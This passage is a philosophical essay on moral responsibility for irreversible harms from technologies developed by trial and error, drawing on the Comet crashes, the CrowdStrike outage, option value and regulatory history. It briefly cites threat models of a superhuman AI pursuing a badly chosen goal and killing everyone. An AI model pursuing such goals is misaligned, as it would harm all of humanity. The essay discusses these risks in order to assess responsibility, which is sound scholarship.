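# Moral responsibility for irreversible harms from iteratively developed powerful technologies

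## Kinds of responsibility and the meaning of iterative development

Moral responsibility for technological harm concerns both who must answer for damage a technology has done and who has a duty to prevent it. Both questions are harder to settle when the damage is irreversible, meaning that restoring the earlier state is impossible or would take so many resources or so long that it would be pointless. Engineers have traditionally made things safe by learning from what broke. Henry Petroski, an engineer and historian at Duke University, told Faith & Leadership that years of trouble-free running at the Fukushima nuclear plant showed only that the plant was working, while its breakdown in 2011 exposed its weaknesses. This kind of learning requires someone to survive and apply the lesson. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Existential Risks* (2002) that with threats to humanity as a whole,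 there is "no opportunity to learn from errors". People elsewhere could learn from the loss of a single city, but no correction would help the people who had lived there.

### Iterative development

Iterative development means improving a technology through repeated cycles of building, using, observing failures and correcting them. Software engineers use the phrase more narrowly, for writing a program in small steps. Larman and Basili (2003), in *Iterative and incremental developments*, date that practice to the mid-1950s. They report that the programmers of Project Mercury, the first American programme to put people in space, worked in half-day cycles and wrote the tests for each small addition before the addition itself. Most failures in such a cycle happen during testing and hurt nobody. In the wider sense of the term, developers also learn from failures that occur in use, which may harm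 the public.

The de Havilland Comet, the first pressurized jet airliner, entered passenger service in May 1952. On 10 January 1954, one broke up in the air near Elba, killing all 35 people aboard. The fleet stopped flying while de Havilland made modifications "to cover every possibility that imagination has suggested". Flights resumed on 23 March. Sixteen days later, another Comet broke up near Naples, killing 21 people. Investigators then put a complete fuselage in a water tank and repeatedly raised and lowered the cabin pressure to simulate flights. The fuselage failed at the corner of a squarish window after about 3,060 pressure cycles, including its actual flights. The Elba aircraft had flown 1,290 times and the Naples aircraft 900.

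De Havilland expected the Comet to last 10,000 flights, and in the summer of 1953, when Comets were already in service, a test fuselage lasted 16,000 cycles. *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1*, a case study by the FAA, the American aviation regulator, explains that the company had earlier pumped the same fuselage up to twice its working pressure, far more than the rules required. This had made the metal at the window corners more resistant to fatigue than the metal in the Comets it sold, so the fatigue test was misleading. From 1956, British rules required manufacturers to run fatigue tests on a cabin that they had not already used for strength tests, and the industry learned from the Comet how pressurized fuselages wear out.

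Software goes through the same cycle much faster. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a routine update for a program that watches Windows computers for attacks, and an error in the update crashed the machines. The update was live for 78 minutes and hit 8.5 million devices, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CrowdStrike Shares How a Rapid Response Content Update Caused Global Outage*. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike* gives Microsoft's estimate that this was under 1% of all Windows devices, and also reports major disruption at hospitals and airlines. Ten days later about 99% of the company's sensors were online again, by CrowdStrike's own count in its *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024). The corrections listed in its *Executive Summary Root Cause Analysis Channel File 291* (2024) include more tests and additional stages of deployment. The 99% figure does not cover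 the losses of people who needed a hospital or a flight that week.

The two cases left very different amounts of time for correction. Comets failed one at a time, and airlines could ground the rest of the fleet. CrowdStrike withdrew its update in little over an hour, but by then it had reached millions of machines. Here, a technology is "powerful" if it meets any of three conditions: it has effects on a very large scale, its effects spread faster than people can respond, or it can act or replicate on its own. Nuclear arsenals qualify by scale alone. Bostrom's example of replication is a mousepox virus that Australian researchers made by accident while trying to make a contraceptive virus for mice, as a form of pest control. It killed every unvaccinated mouse it infected and half of the vaccinated ones. He also lists technologies that were hypothetical when he wrote, including self-replicating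 machines the size of bacteria and an artificial intelligence far beyond human ability that pursues a badly chosen goal.

### Five senses of responsibility

Suppose a company makes solvents at a plant on the edge of a town. It tries a new process that runs hotter and wastes less, and it plans to adjust the settings as it gains experience. In the third week an operator opens a valve, following the written instructions exactly. The reaction runs out of control, toxic gas drifts over the nearest streets, and forty people die. The question "Who is responsible?" now has several correct answers, because "responsible" has several meanings.

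The operator is causally responsible, having caused all or part of the harm. Placani and Broadhead, in *Risk and Responsibility in Context*, follow the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart in separating causal from moral responsibility, since even a falling branch can be responsible for a broken window. The plant manager is responsible by role because safe operation was her job that day, even if she was on holiday. A person can be responsible in either of these ways without deserving blame.

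In a variation of this case, the chemist who developed the process saw two unexplained jumps in temperature during trial runs and left them out of his report because they would have delayed the launch. He is blameworthy, and the company is liable to pay the victims' families even if its directors never heard about the temperature jumps. The law often makes employers pay for what their employees do wrong, and under strict liability it can require payment where nobody was at fault.

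The duty to prevent harm existed before the first batch. Van de Poel and Sand (2023), in *Responsibility beyond Control*, define it as an obligation to "see to it that" something is the case, and they adopt the political philosopher Robert Goodin's account of the supervision this requires. The responsible person must satisfy herself that some process is at work to bring about the result, check from time to time that it is still working, and step in when it is not. Their example is the director of a public transport company, who must see to it that the drivers are competent and the vehicles sound. If a storm or a terrorist attack still kills passengers, the director may have done everything her responsibility required. In the solvent company, the duty to prevent harm would fall on the manager through her role, but it can also fall on someone with no assigned part in safety, such as a visiting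 contractor who notices a stuck pressure gauge.

Philosophers do not agree on a single list. Hart distinguished four main senses of responsibility. One was capacity, the ability to understand what is required, deliberate about it and act on the decision. Here capacity is better treated as a precondition, since nobody disputes that the chemist has it. Vincent, in *A Structured Taxonomy of Responsibility Concepts*, distinguishes six concepts, explains how they relate and identifies several common sources of disputes about responsibility. Two sides in a dispute about the solvent company could easily just be using "responsible" in different senses. Its lawyer could truthfully say that the directors did nothing blameworthy, and a victim's daughter could truthfully reply that the company is responsible.

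Causing harm and being blameworthy for it are forms of backward-looking responsibility, which means being answerable for something that has happened. Liability is also backward-looking, although it creates an obligation to pay in the future. Holding a role and having a duty to prevent harm are forward-looking, which means having a duty now to see that something happens or does not happen. Van de Poel and Sand distinguish the two by the standpoint of the person judging rather than by tense. If an investigator asks years afterwards what the plant manager ought to have been watching, the question is still forward-looking, because the investigator is judging from the manager's position before the release.

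When a harm can be repaired, a society can rely heavily on the backward-looking forms of responsibility. The company pays for the damage, the town rebuilds, and other companies see what the damage cost. The harder a harm is to repair, the more has to be done in advance to prevent it. In Bostrom's limiting case, nobody would be left to blame anyone, so only forward-looking responsibility would have any practical use.

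It therefore matters when somebody has a forward-looking duty. Van de Poel and Sand propose that others may properly assign one to a person only if she knows at least one feasible process that leads to the required result, and can monitor it and intervene so that the result follows under normal circumstances. This condition does not excuse a developer on the grounds that nobody yet knows how to make the new technology safe, unless the developer is compelled to go ahead with it. The solvent company does not know how to run the new process safely, but it does know a reliable way to stop that process from gassing the town, which is to keep using the old one.

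People can also take on responsibility for something they do not yet control, provided they can reasonably expect to gain control of it. Van de Poel and Sand imagine a resident who takes responsibility for traffic safety in her neighbourhood and runs for the city council to get the power she needs. Doing this is usually admirable but not obligatory. They allow that it may become obligatory, depending on how serious and urgent the problem is, whether the person has or could acquire unusual abilities to deal with it, and how closely she is connected with it. All three considerations will often apply strongly to people who build a dangerous technology. Van de Poel and Sand also warn that pursuing control can create new dangers, as a scheme to engineer the climate might.

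### The control and knowledge conditions

Philosophers usually set two conditions for blame. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) describes a control condition, which requires that the person had an adequate degree of freedom in acting, and a knowledge condition, which requires that she was suitably aware of what she was doing. Blame also presupposes that she did something wrong.

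Philosophers disagree about how much control responsibility requires. On one view, the person must have been able to act otherwise. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, whose account van de Poel and Sand adopt, require only that the action came from the person's own capacity to respond to reasons and that the outcome depended in the right way on what she did. By this test, the operator at the solvent plant controlled the movement of his hand, and the gas cloud depended on that movement, so if he escapes blame, it is because of what he did not know.

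The knowledge required for responsibility may include awareness of the action, its moral significance, its consequences and the alternatives to it, though philosophers dispute nearly every item. The dispute about consequences matters most for new technology. Some hold that the person must have believed that the kind of event that occurred could result. Others think it is enough that she believed someone might be harmed. The chemist never imagined a gas cloud over the town; at most he thought that a vessel might burst and injure a worker. The strict view would excuse him for the forty deaths. It would also excuse almost everyone who develops something without precedent, since the exact form of an unprecedented accident is what they are least likely to foresee. That is a strong reason to prefer the looser view. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that writers usually ask what was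 reasonably foreseeable, not what the person actually foresaw.

Ignorance does not always excuse, either. The philosopher Holly Smith called an act or omission a "benighting act" if by it someone leaves herself ignorant that what she does later is wrong, such as throwing away the operating manual unread. If the chemist had avoided looking at the temperature records, most philosophers would blame him for his ignorance and not accept it as an excuse.

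Calling someone to account requires less than blaming her does. Van de Poel and Sand think a reasonable suspicion that she had control is enough to justify demanding an explanation, and a good explanation may then clear her. The solvent company's managers therefore owe the town an account of what happened, whatever the inquiry finds.

### Risk, deep uncertainty and ignorance

What a developer could have foreseen depends on what could be known at the time. In 1921 the economist Frank Knight reserved the word "risk" for uncertainty that people can measure, and Placani and Broadhead build on his distinction. Under risk in this sense, the decision-maker knows the possible outcomes and their probabilities, roughly as an insurer with records of many thousands of house fires does. Under deep uncertainty, the possible outcomes, their probabilities or both are unknown. The solvent company may know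 that the hotter reaction can run away but not how often it will. In the extreme case, the decision-maker doesn't know what could happen at all. Van de Poel and Sand warn that climate engineering, synthetic biology and artificial intelligence may pose dangers that nobody can discover before they occur.

Real cases do not always fit under one heading. De Havilland's engineers knew about metal fatigue, and after the Elba crash they strengthened the wing against it. They did not list fuselage fatigue as a suspected cause, because 16,000 successful test cycles seemed to show that the fuselage could withstand it. They knew about the general danger but failed to imagine that their own strength test had made the specimen more resistant to fatigue. As a result, they believed they had ruled out a danger that they might have measured.

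Some philosophers deny that anyone ever has to choose without probabilities. On the subjective Bayesian view, a probability is a person's degree of confidence, which a rational person always has and revises as evidence comes in. Bostrom reasons in a similar way about the first atomic test, which some people feared at the time would ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that it could not have, but in his view the test still carried an existential risk, because people have to decide using the best estimate available to them.

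Estimates of this kind can differ widely. Bostrom mentions that President Kennedy reportedly once put the chance of nuclear war between the United States and the Soviet Union at between one in three and even, while the mathematician John von Neumann reportedly considered such a war certain. Two insurers with a long record of house fires would tend towards similar estimates, but no such record exists for a catastrophe that has never happened. Placani and Broadhead point out that theories which define probability as a frequency have no settled way of dealing with a single, unrepeatable event. A developer can always state a probability of disaster, but it lacks the authority of an insurer's figure, and the people exposed to the danger are entitled to ask how the developer arrived at it.

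### The parties

The people who control a technology are rarely the ones who understand it best. Researchers often know the most about it but may have no say over its release. Executives decide whether to release it, relying largely on what researchers and engineers choose to report. Investors can withhold money but usually know fewer of the details. Regulators can forbid a product but may know less about it than the firm does. When the Comet entered service, neither the British authorities nor the international aviation body fully understood pressurized flight, and many of their rules, including those on fatigue, did not distinguish between pressurized and unpressurized aircraft. Users decide whether to adopt a technology and how to operate it. A hospital, for example, chooses its security software supplier but does not write the updates.

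A firm can hold a role and can certainly be liable to pay, but philosophers have disagreed for decades about whether it can be blameworthy over and above the people who work for it. Some insist that only individuals bear moral responsibility at all. Placani and Broadhead do not expect that debate to be settled soon, but they think it crucial to find ways of holding corporations to account, since some harms do not trace back to individuals acting alone.

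## What makes a harm irreversible

Every loss is irreversible in the sense that time can't be reversed. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, points out that a man who plays tennis instead of working never gets the afternoon back. If a government delays an oil project in Alaska by five years, people can't get back the years they would have had that oil. This sense of "irreversible" is little help in deciding how careful to be, because it covers a game of tennis as well as the extinction of a species.

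Irreversibility is usually a matter of degree, so it is more useful to ask how much of the earlier state people could restore, and at what cost, than whether they could reverse the harm at all. Eckerström Liedholm's *Persistence and reversibility of wild animal welfare interventions* compares reversing an action to cleaning spilled flour off a floor, where most of the flour comes up easily but the last few grains are almost impossible to find. Similarly, if farmers clear a primary forest, a secondary forest may later grow that looks much the same but has different ecological features, according to *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in an OECD guide to cost-benefit analysis.

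Permanence alone does not justify special care. Sunstein gives the example of losing a wisdom tooth, which is permanent but bothers hardly anyone. Similarly, someone who asks an American court to halt a project before trial must show that the harm would be serious as well as irreparable.

### Lost flexibility and unique losses

Sunstein thinks that people who worry about irreversible harm usually mean one of two things. They may mean that an act closes off choices people might want once they know more, in which case it can be worth paying to keep those choices open. Or they may mean that the thing lost has no real substitute, so no payment matches it. Sunstein calls such things incommensurable with money, but he doesn't think this makes them infinitely valuable. Parents, for example, protect their children against only some dangers, and people will pay only so much to save an endangered species.

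A death is bad mostly because the person who died was unique. Killing someone also closes off every choice she had, but flexibility in Sunstein's sense matters because people expect to learn something. Her death would be just as bad if nobody had anything left to learn.

Both ideas apply to an extinct species. Sunstein treats extinction mainly as the loss of something unique. But the OECD chapter notes that scientists have yet to screen many millions of species for the information they contain, so an extinction may also deprive people of a medicine they would have wanted. The same chapter allows that scientists may one day recreate extinct species. That would bring back the medicine, but it might not satisfy someone who valued the species for its history. Sunstein reports a similar view that an artificial watercourse can't replace a wild river, because part of the river's value lies in its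 origins.

A self-replicating organism that escapes into the wild may at first destroy nothing unique, or nothing at all, but people lose the ability to stop it. Unlike the last few grains of spilled flour, which are harmless, the last few organisms can repopulate the whole area. In a 2002 paper, Bostrom suggested that engineers could confine hypothetical self-replicating machines to sealed environments or make them depend on a chemical that does not exist in the wild. Either measure would preserve the ability to stop the machines, provided that engineers took it before the first release.

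Publishing dangerous knowledge is irreversible even if no harm ever comes of it. The researchers who made the lethal mousepox virus published their work openly, and Bostrom reports a suspicion that a similar alteration would make human smallpox deadlier. Publication itself destroyed nothing, but it cannot be undone, whereas a laboratory that keeps a result secret can still publish it later. Once a result is public, whether anyone gets hurt depends on strangers the researchers cannot control.

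Human extinction would be the greatest possible loss of flexibility, and no payment could match it, but neither idea describes it well. Both assume that somebody will be there to use the flexibility or receive the payment.

### Option value

Economists have analyzed lost flexibility in some detail, and the OECD chapter credits the idea to Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Henry (1974), in *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets*. Arrow and Fisher considered a redwood forest that the authorities could either preserve or open to clear-cut logging, without yet knowing what each choice was worth. Waiting has an extra value because it lets the authorities learn more while both choices are still open. Economists call this option value or quasi-option value. It exists only when the outcome is uncertain, at least one choice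 is irreversible, and people can expect to learn more before they have to decide.

Suppose a company could deploy a new technology today. There is a 90% chance that it is safe and yields a benefit of 100, and a 10% chance that it causes a permanent loss of 500. If the company waits a year, the benefit shrinks to 80 because people go without the technology in the meantime. If the company never deploys, it gains and loses nothing.

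| Situation | Deploy now | Wait a year |
|---|---|---|
| The harm is permanent, and waiting reveals whether the technology is safe | 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 500 = **40** | 0.9 × 80 = **72** |
| The company can stop the harm at a loss of 50, and waiting reveals whether the technology is safe | 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 50 = **85** | 0.9 × 80 = **72** |
| The harm is permanent, and waiting teaches nothing | 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 500 = **40** | 0.9 × 80 − 0.1 × 500 = **22** |

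If the harm is permanent and a year of study would reveal it, the company should wait. If the company could easily stop the harm, it should deploy at once and correct any problem that appears, as in ordinary iterative development.

Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, explains option value as the value of information to someone who has not yet acted. For a company that has decided to wait, learning the truth raises the expected result from 22 to 72, so the information is worth 50. The delay costs 18 (a 90% chance of losing 20), so the net gain over deploying now is 32. When the company can stop the harm, the same information saves it only 5 on average, and the delay still costs 18. Waiting can therefore be a mistake, even though the information never has negative value. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, accused another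 economist of confusing the value of the information with the net gain from waiting.

If the year's study never raises a false alarm, it needs to catch only 36% of dangerous technologies for waiting to do as well as deploying now. If it catches none, the company takes the same risk a year later for a smaller benefit, as in the last row of the table.

The last row covers the dilemma posed by technologies that people can understand only by using them. Fisher and Hanemann accept that the case for some development is stronger when there is no other way to get the information. Their example is oil off the coast of California, where a company has to drill exploratory wells to find out whether there is enough oil to sell. They thought this situation was less common than it might seem, because researchers can often investigate environmental damage without causing it. They also stressed that much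 depends on how much development it takes to learn anything. A few wells may be enough for oil, but even the smallest trial of a self-replicating organism outside a sealed laboratory could turn into a full release.

If the possible loss were 1,000 instead of 500, deploying now would yield −10 on average, and deploying a year later without having learned more would yield −28. The company would do best never to deploy, unless it found a safe way to learn.

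The calculation also assumes that people will act on what they learn, but they may not. Sunstein discusses a 1989 opinion by Stephen Breyer, then an appeals court judge, on an American law that requires agencies to study the environmental effects of a project before they approve it. Breyer argued that an agency does damage by committing itself without the study, because officials are reluctant to tear down something they have nearly finished. A company that deploys a product and promises to withdraw it at the first sign of trouble could easily become just as reluctant. If it expects to give in to pressure to carry on, it may do better to bind itself in advance, a kind of commitment that Sunstein compares to Ulysses and the Sirens.

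### The costs of caution

Waiting can be irreversible too. Pindyck (1990) observes in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* that most investment spending is a sunk cost, which the firm cannot recover. Government spending on precautions is often sunk too. Precautions can also create new dangers. Sunstein's example is that countries that burn less coal and oil to limit climate change may rely more on nuclear power, which can cause irreversible harm of its own. He concludes that people usually have to weigh several irreversible losses against one another, and this is a problem for precautionary rules that simply require people to avoid irreversible harm.

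The most serious cost of caution is the lives that a delayed technology would have saved. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, makes this argument about artificial intelligence far beyond human ability. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks such a system might cure most of what kills them. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. In his simplest model, people have 40 years left to live on average without the technology and 1,400 years with it, unless it kills everyone at once. If x is the probability that it does, launching raises life expectancy as long as

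(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any x below about 97%.

Bostrom then allows for researchers making the technology safer over time. In most of the cases he considers, the best delay is at most a few years. If safety improves very slowly, launching sooner is usually better in his model, because waiting achieves little and people go on dying. The same reasoning applies in the last row of the table. If the initial risk is extremely high and safety hardly improves, it is best in his model never to launch.

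The 97% figure depends heavily on the size of the benefit. If the technology added only 20 years to people's lives, the same formula would give a limit of about 33%. Bostrom also deliberately counts only people who are alive now, and he warns in his online post of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that other important factors would matter to an overall judgment. He pointed out in his 2002 paper that extinction is a far greater harm if the welfare of future generations counts, so anyone who counts it will accept much less risk than the model allows.

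Everyone who dies during a delay is gone for good, but the survivors can end the delay whenever they decide it was a mistake, and no more people will die because of it. After a launch that kills everyone, nobody is left to change course. So even if a delay and a launch carried the same expected number of deaths, the delay would leave people better able to correct their error.

It also matters who bears each loss. The heart patient faces both the danger of the operation and the danger of going without it. A launch, however, would expose a healthy twenty-year-old to the same immediate danger as a dying man of eighty, although she could wait much longer. A delay would take away the dying man's only chance, so considering who bears the loss does not always favour caution. Sunstein warns that the burden of keeping society's options open may fall on those least able to bear it, citing genetic engineering,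 whose benefits poor countries are likely to feel most. Anyone who proposes a delay therefore owes an explanation to the people it would harm, as a developer does to the people a launch would endanger.

### Three grades of irreversible harm

Irreversible harms also differ in who survives them. After an irreplaceable loss, the victims are still alive. After mass death, the victims are dead but their society survives. After total destruction, nobody remains to hold anyone to account. People normally respond to wrongdoing by restoring what they can, compensating the victims, punishing the wrongdoers and learning from what happened. Fewer of these responses are possible as the harm gets worse.

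Suppose gas from the solvent plant permanently blinds a worker. The company can compensate him, but money will not match what he has lost. Sunstein's *Irreparability as Irreversibility* (2018) describes some losses as irreparable because the available remedies are inadequate, or because outsiders can never know whether they are adequate. The legal blog Comparative Patent Remedies (2018) notes that Sunstein also distinguishes losses that money cannot match from losses that courts do not know how to value. The worker has probably suffered both kinds. A court can estimate his lost earnings, but it cannot measure what seeing his children was worth to him. Still, he is alive to receive the money and to say whether it helps. A court can also punish the chemist who hid the temperature jumps, and other companies can learn to check for them.

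The worker can also forgive. The philosopher Arendt, in *On forgiveness*, saw forgiveness as a remedy for the fact that nobody can undo what they have done. But forgiveness repairs relations between people, so there must be someone alive on each side.

Now suppose that the gas kills nearly everyone in the town. The people with the strongest claim to compensation are dead, along with many of the relatives who would have claimed on their behalf. The company may not have enough money to compensate the remaining claimants. It is doubtful that anyone can forgive the company on behalf of the dead. Punishment is still possible but has an upper limit, because a court can imprison the chemist for life whether he helped to kill forty people or forty thousand. Learning from the disaster is the least impaired of these responses, although it does not help the dead. Other towns can move their plants or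 ban the process, as later airline passengers benefited from what investigators learned about the Comet.

Total destruction rules out all of these responses. Which harms count as terminal depends partly on whose society is in question. Bostrom classes a genocide that wipes out a whole people as a terminal harm on a local scale. Outsiders may punish the killers and learn from the crime, but none of the victims survive to accuse anyone. He also treats permanent enslavement as terminal. Enslaved people could still rightly blame those responsible, but they would have no power to punish them or obtain compensation.

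### Discharging responsibility in advance

These differences support an argument that people can discharge their responsibility for total destruction only before it happens:

1. People can discharge responsibility for a harm either beforehand, by taking due care to prevent it, or afterwards, by answering for it.
2. Answering for a harm means restoring the loss, compensating for it, accepting punishment, seeking forgiveness or helping others to learn from it.
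3. Each of these requires another person who is alive after the harm and able to receive the payment, impose the punishment, grant the forgiveness or use the lesson.
4. Total destruction leaves no such person.
5. Therefore, people can discharge responsibility for total destruction only beforehand.

The second premise is the easiest to dispute. Suppose a developer survives alone in a bunker for a few weeks after his technology has killed everyone else. Someone who believes that wrongdoers deserve to suffer might say that his remorse is a way of answering for what he did. Remorse would show that he understood what he had done, but it would give nothing to the people he killed, and it is hard to see how it could settle what he owed them. He would be blameworthy even with nobody left to blame him, but the argument concerns what he could do about the harm.

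The first premise allows for more than safety engineering. People can answer for a dangerous decision as soon as they have made it. Before any gas escaped from the solvent plant, the company could have dismissed the chemist for hiding the temperature jumps, and a regulator could have fined the company. Backward-looking responsibility is therefore still useful where total destruction is possible, as long as others hold people to account for the risks they have taken before the harm occurs.

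This kind of early accounting matters because the threat of later punishment cannot deter total destruction. A company that expects to pay for an explosion has a reason to prevent it, but nobody can sue or imprison anyone after everyone is dead. A selfish developer may fear his own death, but he loses the same thing whether the technology kills only him or everyone, so that fear gives him no additional reason to protect the other eight billion people. Bostrom makes the related point that markets may supply too little protection against such risks because the whole world benefits from it, including those who haven't paid.

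Where total destruction is possible, a developer has to decide how much care is enough, and take that care, before going ahead. The conclusion leaves open how much that is, which depends on the probability of disaster and on what people would lose by going without the technology. It also doesn't require the developer to succeed, since a developer could take every reasonable precaution and still be unlucky, like van de Poel and Sand's transport director.

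## When trial and error is a defensible way to learn

A developer who has to take precautions must first find out what could go wrong, and often the quickest way is to build the thing and watch what happens. Several influential writers have argued that people facing complicated problems have no better method than trial and error. Most of them were writing about government, but much of what they wrote also applies to technology.

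### The case for small steps

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, the philosopher argued that nobody can predict the general course of a society, because it depends on what people will come to know. Nobody can predict that knowledge without already having it. Popper concluded that plans to remake a whole society at once were bound to fail. He recommended piecemeal social engineering, which the encyclopedia entry *piecemeal social engineering* describes as small-scale reform that people keep amending in the light of experience.

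According to Cornelissen's *Politics between philosophy and polemics* (2014), Popper also thought that only piecemeal reform let citizens take full responsibility for their political decisions. Cornelissen objects that Popper's scientific method can show which means work but not which ends to choose. This is also a problem for technology, because people must agree on what counts as an error before they can correct it. Hudson Institute's *Technological Innovation* gives the example of the car, which once killed about 50,000 Americans a year. Fatal accidents were unknown on army bases with a speed limit of 15 miles an hour, yet most Americans apparently preferred the deaths to driving that slowly. Learning the death toll from experience could not settle whether the car was a mistake.

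The political scientist Charles Lindblom's partial answer was that people work out their ends and means together. Lindblom (1959), in *The science of "muddling" through*, imagined an official in charge of inflation policy. The official could try to rank every value at stake, list every possible policy, from strict central control to a completely free market, and calculate which policy achieves the most. Lindblom thought this was feasible only for very simple problems. Alternatively, the official could aim mainly at stable prices, give some weight to a few other goals such as full employment, and compare a limited number of policies. The University of Utah's *"Muddling Through"?* summarizes this second method as one in which choosing goals and analysing policies are closely intertwined. The official finds out how much unemployment he would accept for the sake of stable prices by comparing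 policies that trade one for the other.

Aaron Wildavsky, another political scientist, defended trial and error more combatively. On 1 April 1979, days after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, he wrote a letter to *American Scientist* denying that the accident had proved him wrong. *Trial Without Error* (Wildavsky, 1979) attacked the idea that people should try new things only with a guarantee against error. He thought the steam engine would never have passed such a test. The Hudson Institute makes a similar point about aspirin, which can cause ulcers and stomach bleeding and might well not be approved if it were introduced now.

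Wildavsky also claimed that forbidding small errors leads to large ones. The possible harms are endless compared with those that have occurred, so guarding against all of them is extremely expensive. Small producers cannot afford it, and a few large organizations take over. Society then has fewer alternatives and has already spent much of what it would need to deal with a surprise, so a surprise is more likely to be a catastrophe. Wildavsky preferred to rely more on resilience, the capacity to overcome difficulties after they occur. For energy this meant using many different sources, and he would have limited nuclear power if it had threatened to dominate the industry.

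His letter contains no data on whether safety rules concentrate industries in this way, and the effect presumably varies by industry. Resilience also requires people who are still able to respond. Wildavsky recognized this to some extent. He would have guarded in advance against the most likely or most dangerous evils, and in *Searching for Safety* he agreed that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm. He favoured prevention where people can predict the danger and know what to do about it. A new technology may meet neither condition, even if its failure could be catastrophic.

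### Five assumptions

Trial and error works only if people can survive their errors, notice them in time, trace them to a cause, correct them, and learn from them what to expect at the next, larger step. *Averting Catastrophe* (Morone and Woodhouse 1988), a study of how American regulators handled dangerous civilian technologies, similarly argues that errors must do tolerably little harm and that understandable evidence of them must arrive fairly soon.

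Learning by trial and error depends on surviving the errors. Nuclear regulators never relied on ordinary trial and error, because the harm from a serious accident was obviously unacceptable. They assumed that designers and operators would make mistakes, and they required a containment building that could withstand the worst accident they considered credible. Reactors then grew so large that regulators could no longer count on containment, so for reactors built after 1966 they concentrated on preventing mistakes from causing a meltdown. A mistake that the public could have survived with a small reactor might have been a disaster with a large one. It also matters who survives. The airline industry survived the Comet crashes and learned from them, but the 56 people aboard the two aircraft died. Whether anyone may expose people to such a risk without their consent is a separate moral question.

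Trial and error also depends on people noticing errors in time to correct them. Wentworth (2022), in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, gives the example of leaded petrol, which made engines run more smoothly. No ordinary laboratory test would have revealed the damage that lead did to people. That would have required a large-scale test lasting decades, which the public in effect underwent. According to Morone and Woodhouse, persuasive evidence against the pesticide DDT took about 25 years to accumulate. People can also make errors harder to notice. Wentworth imagines a software executive who pays programmers to reduce the error messages on her dashboard. They remove the messages, and the program goes on failing silently. The chemist at the solvent company did much the same when he left the temperature jumps out of his report.

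**Tracing the cause.** Suppose a police department puts more officers in the subway and crime falls. Morone and Woodhouse point out that the economy or the weather may explain the fall, and that crime might also have risen even if the new tactic was helping. A department that learns the wrong lesson will apply it elsewhere. But mistaken lessons can occasionally do good. When farmers complained that pesticides were killing their livestock, investigators mostly found careless use or wrong labels, but the complaints encouraged scientists to develop better tests.

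Some errors are physically hard to correct. American farmers sprayed arsenic compounds on their crops for decades, and when Morone and Woodhouse wrote, the residue was still ruining rice in parts of the Mississippi Valley. Other errors are physically easy to correct but politically hard. The British historian of science David Collingridge described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. Early in a technology's life, society could still control it but does not know enough about its effects. Later the effects are clear, but by then people depend on the technology, and those with an interest in it resist control. Expanding a technology's use slowly preserves some ability to change course, but it also delays evidence about its effects.

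The law review article *Social Control of Technological Risks* argues that the tension Collingridge identified is real but often manageable. A new technology may do harm in a familiar way. For example, engineers can work out much of what a new fuel-burning engine will emit before anyone sells it. Regulators often lose the first political fights over such a product and win later ones, as the harm grows and the means of control improve. But the article adds that this delay is tolerable only if nature does not suddenly collapse or change irreversibly in the meantime.

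Trial and error is easier to defend when each trial teaches developers about the next step. In the early 1950s, engineers feared that boiling water would make a reactor unstable. They let the water boil in small experimental reactors, found that the reactors remained controllable, and went on to design larger boiling-water reactors. Morone and Woodhouse think that deliberately melting down a large reactor would have taught the engineers much less. A meltdown can take many courses, and a single test would show only one of them. Tests can also miss a danger because nobody thinks to look for it. Wentworth imagines that an AI designs a cheap fusion generator that people can build in a garage. It works as promised, and millions of people build one before someone discovers that it is easy to turn into a bomb. The trials had tested only whether it produced power.

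### Combining caution with learning

Morone and Woodhouse, who had expected to find that American regulators had done badly, found that trial and error had worked better for pesticides than they had thought possible. Soon after farmers began to use inorganic pesticides in the 1870s, beekeepers noticed that their bees were dying. Entomologists enclosed a tree and its bees in netting, sprayed it as usual, and found that a high proportion of the bees died. By the 1890s experts were telling farmers to spray only after their trees had finished blossoming. Later errors took longer to discover and correct, but Morone and Woodhouse concluded that most Americans were safer from pesticides in the 1980s than a generation or two earlier.

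They were more impressed by the handling of recombinant DNA, which involves splicing genetic material from one organism into another. In the mid-1970s many people feared that altered bacteria would escape from laboratories and cause epidemics. The National Institutes of Health, the US medical research agency, prohibited six classes of experiment. It required researchers doing other experiments to use secure laboratories and organisms that were unlikely to survive outside them. Researchers then tested some of the worst cases anyone had imagined. As results came in and experience accumulated without any known health problems, the agency gradually lifted the prohibitions and most of the other restrictions.

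Morone and Woodhouse recommend this procedure for dangerous technologies in general. Regulators should begin by assuming the worst and protecting against it, then reduce their uncertainty through tests and careful monitoring, and tighten or relax the rules according to what they learn. Unlike Lindblom's official, who can simply react to whatever goes wrong, a regulator following Morone and Woodhouse makes sure beforehand that errors will be survivable and easy to detect. Where evidence would arrive too slowly, developers can try several approaches at once, as the builders of the first atomic bomb did when they did not know which way of enriching uranium would work.

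The record that Morone and Woodhouse describe only partly supports their argument. They studied five kinds of risk in one country, and they attribute part of its good outcomes to luck and to harms that might not yet have appeared. They acknowledge that recombinant DNA was the easiest of their cases, because researchers could contain and test it. Scientists could not do the same with the atmosphere, so they had to rely on theory and computer models to study ozone damage and global warming. Morone and Woodhouse suspected even then that climate policy was not cautious enough.

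Gene drives, which spread a genetic change through a wild population faster than ordinary inheritance would, are a harder case. *Technology Governance* describes recommendations that researchers proceed in phases and decide beforehand what evidence would justify moving to the next one. But the recommendations don't include detailed standards for the results, such as how stable a gene drive must remain as the organisms evolve, so researchers could follow the procedure and still use criteria that were too weak.

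### The arithmetic of repeated trials

Suppose that each trial of a technology carries a 1% risk of disaster, independently of the others. The chance of completing 50 trials without a disaster is 0.99<sup>50</sup>, or about 61%, so the risk of at least one is

1 − 0.99<sup>50</sup> ≈ 39%.

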